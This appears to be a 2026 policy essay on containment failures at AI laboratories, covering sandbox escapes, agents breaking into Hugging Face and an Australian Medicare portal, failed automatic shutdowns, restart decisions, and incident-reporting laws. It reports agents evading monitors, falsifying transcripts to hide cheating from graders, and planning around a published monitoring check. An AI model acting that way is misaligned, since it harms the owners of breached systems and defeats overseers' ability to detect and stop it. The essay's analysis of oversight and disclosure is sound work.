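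The repair for the wrong network setting is a connection test before every run. To check that the test works, someone can leave a connection open on purpose and see whether a run is still allowed to start. Moving staff addresses a systemic cause if too few people had been checking environments. To show that the move worked, Anthropic would need to measure something like the share of environments that a person had tried to break out of before use, rather than the number of people transferred.

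Pausing the training environments could serve two purposes: fixing any leaks in them and correcting anything in them that teaches a model to cheat. Only the first fits Anthropic's July diagnosis of an operational failure. The second fits its September view that the models' behaviour was itself serious. Testing that second repair would mean putting the next model into the same situations and checking whether it attacks less often. If a laboratory doesn't specify the purpose of the pause, it can declare either kind of repair complete.

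### The restart of 28 August and the September escape

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security, it wanted to do smaller training runs first to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". That order was sensible, but OpenAI did not say in its statement what result would have kept the large run on hold. It started the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing the plan.

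On 20 September a research model in training got out of its sandbox. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) follows OpenAI's account of the episode. The model had to identify a blogger from biographical details and clues. Its search tool returned irrelevant results and its attempts to reach search engines failed, but it found that one supporting network service was still reachable. It used that service to reach a public chatbot and tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions, 14 containing clues about the blogger and four asking for ways to search the web or leave the sandbox. It never identified the blogger.

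The harm was slight, and the model may have been unrelated to the run that restarted in August. Still, this incident tested the new monitoring better than the replay did, because the model, the task and the escape route were all different. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

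Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a review of past logs found other agents had reached outside services in the same way, and that the monitor had rated some cases as less serious than they were. It sometimes treated an agent's failure to get a useful answer as evidence that the agent had not breached containment. A separate detector for unusual traffic might have helped, but its settings excluded the environment where the run took place.

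OpenAI stopped all training, testing and internal use involving tools for its most capable models. It added two independent blocks, either of which should have prevented the escape, and decided to start a fresh training run instead of continuing with this model. That decision was well founded because, according to OpenAI, the model's training had already penalised this behaviour. The model did it anyway, so more of the same penalty would have been a weak repair.

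Zinner observes that OpenAI was specific about the network but vague about the failed shutdown, about which it wrote only "We are addressing these operational gaps." But the failed shutdown was the systemic fault, because it would have let an escape by any route continue.

OpenAI described a much better repair in November. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job now has an identifier, and the software running a model must get permission from a central service, Control Room, before the model produces more output. If someone stops the job, the service denies permission. If the service fails, every frontier research model stops until it recovers. This is a true barrier because the model can't continue without permission.

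A stop takes at most 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, but in September most of the two and a half hours passed before anyone made that decision. Control Room can shorten this delay only because a monitor can trigger the stop without waiting for a person, and the monitor still has to detect the problem. OpenAI should report the time from an agent's first forbidden connection to its last action, which would include every delay.

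### What evidence a restart needs

OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Before restarting, it used teams of its own agents to try to break out of the repaired environments. Researchers gave the agents code and hints, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI admitted that the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It then repaired the flaws they had used.

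This is far better evidence than OpenAI appears to have had on 7 July, because the test could fail and did. But in the statement in The Tribune, OpenAI reports only that it found no way out that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. A route that took effort, or one that the monitors would notice, could still exist.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and it shows that a repair does not protect users until it is released. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had removed the underlying fault from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version at the time. Users therefore kept running the faulty version.

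Fixing many flaws doesn't show how many are left, but two teams searching separately can give a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, leaving about four. If they had only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 still to find, and nobody should restart with that many left.

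The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Two teams of agents built on the same model will also think of similar attacks. OpenAI could reduce this problem by adding a team of people or of agents built on another company's model, but it would still have to repeat the exercise for each more capable model.

A safety case is a way of setting out such evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice has a history in safety-critical industries. At the end of September OpenAI proposed that developers build a safety case for reinforcement learning, based on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Its recommendations, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training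 AI models safer*, include attacking every service a model could touch, keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically before it does harm. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) was not sure that the proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out fully would put the industry far ahead of where it was. The September run is a reason for caution because it already had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was only partly true.

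A safety case would be more useful if it named, for each assumption, an observation that would defeat it and the required response. In September, the chatbot's first reply defeated the first assumption. Permission to run should have lapsed then, without debate. Control Room makes this possible because every agent task now needs an approved safety case and the service can withdraw permission within seconds. Someone who didn't write the safety case still needs to critique its argument.

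### Whether an outsider must agree

OpenAI decides for itself when to restart. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage and ruled out live internet access in frontier training. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions but does not have to. No one outside the company had to approve the October restart, which OpenAI announced three weeks later.

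Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, would leave the decision with the laboratories. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that containment was "as simple as engineering", which meant finding the cause, fixing it and improving the process. He also welcomed outside auditors. Zinner points out that this does not settle whether auditors would see the evidence before the laboratory decides or only afterwards.

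Huang's position has some merit. The engineers know the systems best, and a company can decide against its own interests, as OpenAI did in September when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found the model deceptive and prone to exceeding its instructions. AI companies also worry that outside evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Outside approval also guarantees little, since Defra had to approve the restart at Pirbright and did so without checking that its own condition had been met.

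Outside experts can have a say in a restart without having a veto over it. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the investigating board made 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before flying again, and an outside group of experts judged whether it had done so. In summer 2005 the group concluded that NASA had not fully met three of them, including the one about debris from the fuel tank. NASA launched Discovery that July anyway. A large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year. The group couldn't stop the launch, but because of its review the public knew which recommendations were still unmet, and NASA could not claim that the foam loss was a surprise.

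AI laboratories could accept the same terms now, without a new law. Before restarting after any incident in which an agent entered somebody else's system, they would show outsiders the findings, repairs and test results, and the outsiders would publish a list of what remained undone. An 11-day pause leaves enough time for this, since METR and Redwood needed six days on site for a much larger inquiry in August. This review would not be enough for a model that could do catastrophic damage on its first escape. In that case, an outsider would need the power to block a restart, which only a government can give.

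On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. By then, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but it told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents, so the delay doesn't count as one of its repairs.

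OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. It also suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI calculated its own scores with internal code, and nobody outside the company can check them.

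## Notifying others and publishing the findings

Outsiders can check only what a laboratory tells them, and some need to hear from it long before the report is finished. A company whose server an agent has entered needs to know within hours, while changing its passwords will still help. An explanation of why the agent was there can wait a month if the extra time makes it better.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

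The laboratory should first notify the owners of the systems that the agent reached, because they may still be exposed and only they can secure those systems. It should then notify the supplier of any flawed software, since the supplier's other customers are using the same software. Regulators come next, then other laboratories, and finally the public. This order reflects urgency, and the laboratory can send the first three notices on the same afternoon.

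An early warning can also help the investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They had not yet connected their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, but they contacted the company so that it could replace the logins. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server while investigating. The two companies were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

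Suppliers need technical details that the public shouldn't have yet. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the supplier 90 days before publishing, but only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The seven-day limit should apply to a flaw that an agent has used to get out of a sandbox.

It isn't always obvious who was affected. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic told the package registry about it and contacted the security company whose credentials the package had stolen. Anthropic doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems, who might also have wanted to know.

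A useful first notice can be short. It should give the time of the access in UTC, the accounts and addresses the agent used, what it read or changed, whether the way in is still open, and what the laboratory doesn't know yet. It should also give the name and telephone number of a person to contact. That is enough for the recipient to search its own logs, and a fuller account can follow.

| Incident | When the laboratory knew | When it told those affected | Who told the public, and when |
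|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | The same day | OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | 24 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, late September |
| New South Wales government site | Around the start of October | Within 48 hours, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI, at the hearing of 6 October |

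### The Medicare portal

The third row shows by far the longest delay. An internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. It gained access to the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in San Francisco).

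According to OpenAI's later email to the agency, the model found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of some program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information. Arab48, relaying the Associated Press, reports that the information the model took became public later anyway.

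The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. Nobody is known to have noticed anything for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days before it emailed the agency, and the portal stayed online for five more days after the agency received the email. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but may have done so earlier, so it may have taken longer than 29 days to tell the agency.

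In that time anyone else could have found the same flaw. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as claiming that the usual gap between somebody detecting a flaw and somebody exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. That claim is about flaws in general, and this one wasn't public, but an agent had come across it while looking up spending figures, so it can't have been very well hidden.

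OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. OpenAI had called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the agency seems to have handled it as one, spending the next few days checking that the vulnerability existed. It confirmed this the following Tuesday, rated the incident "low" in impact, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September, nine days after the email.

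The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, explained that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its own delay. Both organisations wanted to understand the incident before telling others, but the people they delayed telling could have helped them do so.

OpenAI had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox. HeadTopics reports that Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, about a week before the formal notice. Altman may not have known about the breach then, but somebody at his company had recorded it weeks earlier. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and the choice of inbox.

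People notified of a breach may also want secrecy. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was about to publish. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Such a request is reasonable while a vulnerability can still be exploited, but the portal had already been offline for three days. Affected organisations should be able to request a short delay while they make repairs, but not to veto publication.

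### The hearing and the review

At the parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Altman had declined to appear. Besides citing the wish to establish the facts, Kwon said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation, so they looked for technical people to tell (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Other laboratories can prevent this by listing a government contact as well as a security inbox for each country in their incident plans.

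Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies people even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. The New South Wales case, in which live monitoring triggered the alert, suggests that this can be done. But it is only one case, and OpenAI described it while under heavy criticism. The median delay in notifying the more than 100 organisations it has informed would be a better test.

OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for publication. According to a news report quoted in the Australian emails, these are six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before the email.

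Older incidents take longer to find. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of past data. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) covered whether Australia's laws, agencies and information-sharing were fit for such an incident. They didn't cover why the agent behaved as it did or why OpenAI waited, so the review was not set up to investigate the containment failure.

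On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government withheld the report and its findings. The public learnt of the nine-day delay within government only on 23 November, when a minister tabled the emails at a senator's request. The government would have a stronger case for asking AI companies to publish uncomfortable findings if it had published its own.

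The recommendations are also softer than some headlines suggested. The third says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese did promise a regulator that can fine companies. He also promised that national standards specifying how to notify the government would be ready by the end of the year. Legislation is due in 2027.

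UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists six duties under consideration. Companies would have to:

- keep safety controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- keep up with changes to the standards

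The review also asked officials to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. The offence could apply to a developer that hadn't taken reasonable measures against such harm.

It remains unsettled whether the June breach was itself a crime. Arab48 describes the question as unresolved, which fits the evidence better than HeadTopics' report that the agent broke no current law. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, not because they had found that none took place. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to prove when a model chose the target.

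### What existing laws require

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary but has been signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a narrower category, the "critical safety incident".

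| Law or code | What triggers a report | Deadline | An escape from an internal test that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | Usually not covered, unless the agent took personal data or did serious damage |
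| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for the rest | Arguably covered if the agent broke into another organisation |
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Covered only through the deception clause, and doubtful |
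| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Close to California's list after amendment | 72 hours | The same doubt |

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest candidate for a reportable incident under the European code. Agents gained administrator-level access to another company's live systems, which is a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

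A company's lawyers could reply that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms, because the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. They could also cite the Act's exemption for research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exempt because it was a commercial product, but it played a much smaller part in the attack.

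In Anthropic's most serious incident, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic hasn't published what the rows contained, but if they described identifiable Europeans, the clause on fundamental rights might apply.

Under SB 53, a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is sensible, because without it a laboratory that tested whether a model could fool a monitor would have to report to the state each time the model succeeded.

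The exception probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face case. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against an assigned target, but the agents also tried to falsify their own records to hide their cheating from the scoring program, which the test wasn't designed to elicit.

It is less clear whether the deception worked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of some transcripts. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the final logs that its graders or monitors receive. The statute covers a model that *uses* deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, so a failed attempt might still qualify.

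The last condition, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet because SB 53 sets a very high threshold for such risk. OpenAI could argue that faking a few log entries in a hacking exercise falls far short of that threshold. A regulator could answer that a model able to take over one company's servers and disguise what it did could do the same to a hospital network. Both readings are reasonable, but the developer applies the test first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that it made that decision.

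The Medicare breach and the chatbot questions of 20 September would almost certainly fall outside SB 53. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every three months. A summary might mention such events in passing, but far too late to help anyone fix a vulnerability.

New York nearly had a wider rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model that acted autonomously without a user asking it to, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That describes the agents at Hugging Face fairly well. Later amendments brought the definition closer to California's but kept the shorter deadline.

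None of these provisions requires a laboratory to notify an organisation whose systems the laboratory's agent has broken into. Reports go to the AI Office in Brussels or to a state agency. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly put the duty to report on whoever held the data, and an organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

A better trigger for notification would be what the agent reached. If an agent entered someone else's system without permission, the laboratory would tell the owner within 48 hours and a regulator within five days, even if no one had been harmed. The regulator would receive many minor reports, so the form should take minutes to fill in. A regulator could manage OpenAI's hundred or more notifications and see from them whether the same fault kept recurring.

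### Probes and bills in the United States

American officials are already investigating without an incident law. The Federal Trade Commission, which has general authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Hawley is investigating what OpenAI knew before the attack. Neither appears to have published findings. Hawley's Republican Party loses control of the Senate in January, so he will then need Democratic support to compel anyone to answer.

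The AI Kill Switch Act is the main federal proposal for compulsory reporting. It sets a 15-day limit and excludes structured testing. Two other bills would create an investigation board with the power to examine incidents after they happen. None of the three has become law, and any that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The sponsors of the Kill Switch bill could conveniently remove the exclusion then.

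OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it would welcome compulsory disclosure because a rule would set clear expectations. Companies often welcome rules that have not yet been drafted, so the useful test will be whether OpenAI accepts a rule that requires disclosure of incidents in its own internal research.

### What to publish, and what to hold back

The events of July are the best evidence that publication helps others. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its three incidents. Anthropic then warned Irregular, which led to warnings for other laboratories. Without OpenAI's announcement, some of those organisations might still not know about the incidents.

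However, a candid report gives a company's opponents material to use against it, so a company that looks for incidents and publishes them can appear worse than one that never looks. California's lawsuit relies on incidents that OpenAI reported itself, and Hawley's letter used figures from the outside inquiry that OpenAI had invited.

Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million, and that a hidden incident has a one in ten chance of coming out. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless being caught costs more than $100 million. If legal protection for prompt reporting cut the cost of disclosure to $5 million, that threshold would fall to $50 million.

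Australia seems to be moving in this direction, since HeadTopics reports that companies making timely reports should receive some protection from penalties. American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless they committed a crime. Such protection should cover fines but not the victim's claim for damages, because the victim was not a party to the agreement with the regulator.

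Concealing a security failure can also be a crime. Hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and hid the breach from the commission. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022. The commission is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

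The risk of spreading attack methods is a more legitimate reason to withhold details. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack almost step by step and identifies some of the software flaws. Anthropic promised to release only one lightly redacted transcript, to protect the organisations involved. AI agents may also read these documents. Agents in the July test had read the public paper on their exercise and planned around a check it described, so a detailed account of one escape could help other agents escape.

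A laboratory can publish at once what kind of control failed and what has replaced it. It can give the working details to the supplier and to other laboratories in confidence, then publish them after users have had time to install a fix. Other laboratories need to know that a model can use a shared package server to get out of containment, but most don't need the commands it used.

This argument doesn't justify leaving decisions out of a report. Knowing that an on-call engineer let a test continue, or that a manager approved a restart, doesn't help anyone break into a computer. Danger also isn't the usual reason for redactions. Those that Wijk and colleagues explain mostly protect OpenAI's intellectual property, and one removes half of the name an agent chose for itself.

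### How to judge a published report

A reader can ask six questions of any report on a containment failure:

- **Scope:** Which dates, systems and questions does it cover, and who chose them?
- **Decisions:** Who decided what, and what did they know at the time? Job titles are enough.
- **Causes:** Does it go beyond the failed part to the procedures that let it fail?
- **Gaps:** Which records are missing, and could they change the conclusions?
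- **Actions:** Does each repair have an owner and a date?
- **Verification:** Has someone outside the organisation's control checked the account against the evidence?

The table applies them to OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's July report, AISI's public account and the report by METR and Redwood.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clear: technical lessons, with the review of its processes left for later | Partly clear: 141,006 runs, without saying how it chose them | Clear: 122 runs of seven models over four days | Very clear, including what OpenAI excluded |
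| Decisions | Some, such as the advice of 27 June, but no reasons and nobody named for the restart | When it halted tests and told people; nothing on who approved the set-up | Admits that it failed to revisit a judgement about internet access; no date or role | None; outside the agreed scope |
| Causes | Training, impossible tasks, monitoring and escalation, but not why warnings stayed within teams | Missing checks on both companies' sides, but not why they were missing | Task design, internet access, instructions and monitoring | The test and the agents' cooperation; safeguards and training excluded |
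| Gaps | Little on missing records | Calls its account provisional; no estimate of what the search missed | States that it can't tell what the agents believed or how common this is | Detailed, with estimates of how much is missing |
| Actions | Many, without owners or dates | General, apart from a promise to publish a transcript within a week | Several, without owners or dates | Outside the agreed scope |
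| Verification | CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI published no report from it | Under discussion with METR | METR review intended; GitHub confirmed breaches of its terms | Independent authors, relying on data that OpenAI supplied |

Adding up marks for each column would be unfair to METR and Redwood, because they could hardly set deadlines for OpenAI's engineers. Their report is the best of the four on gaps, and it gives readers the information they need to disagree with it.

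AISI gave the best account of its decisions, admitting in one sentence that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner. As a government body that sells no models, it probably had less to lose by admitting this. But OpenAI's summary contains a similar admission about early signals, so companies can make such admissions too. Neither organisation has said who made the decisions, when, or on what information.

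The row on actions is the weakest. The three organisations that ran the tests all promised better monitoring and tighter controls, but none gave an owner or a date for any of these promises. A reader who comes back in a year will find it hard to tell whether the organisations kept them.

The checklist measures how much a report discloses, not whether it is accurate. On 30 July, Anthropic would have scored well for giving the exact number of runs it had searched. But those runs did not include the January incident, which only someone with access to Anthropic's other records could have found.
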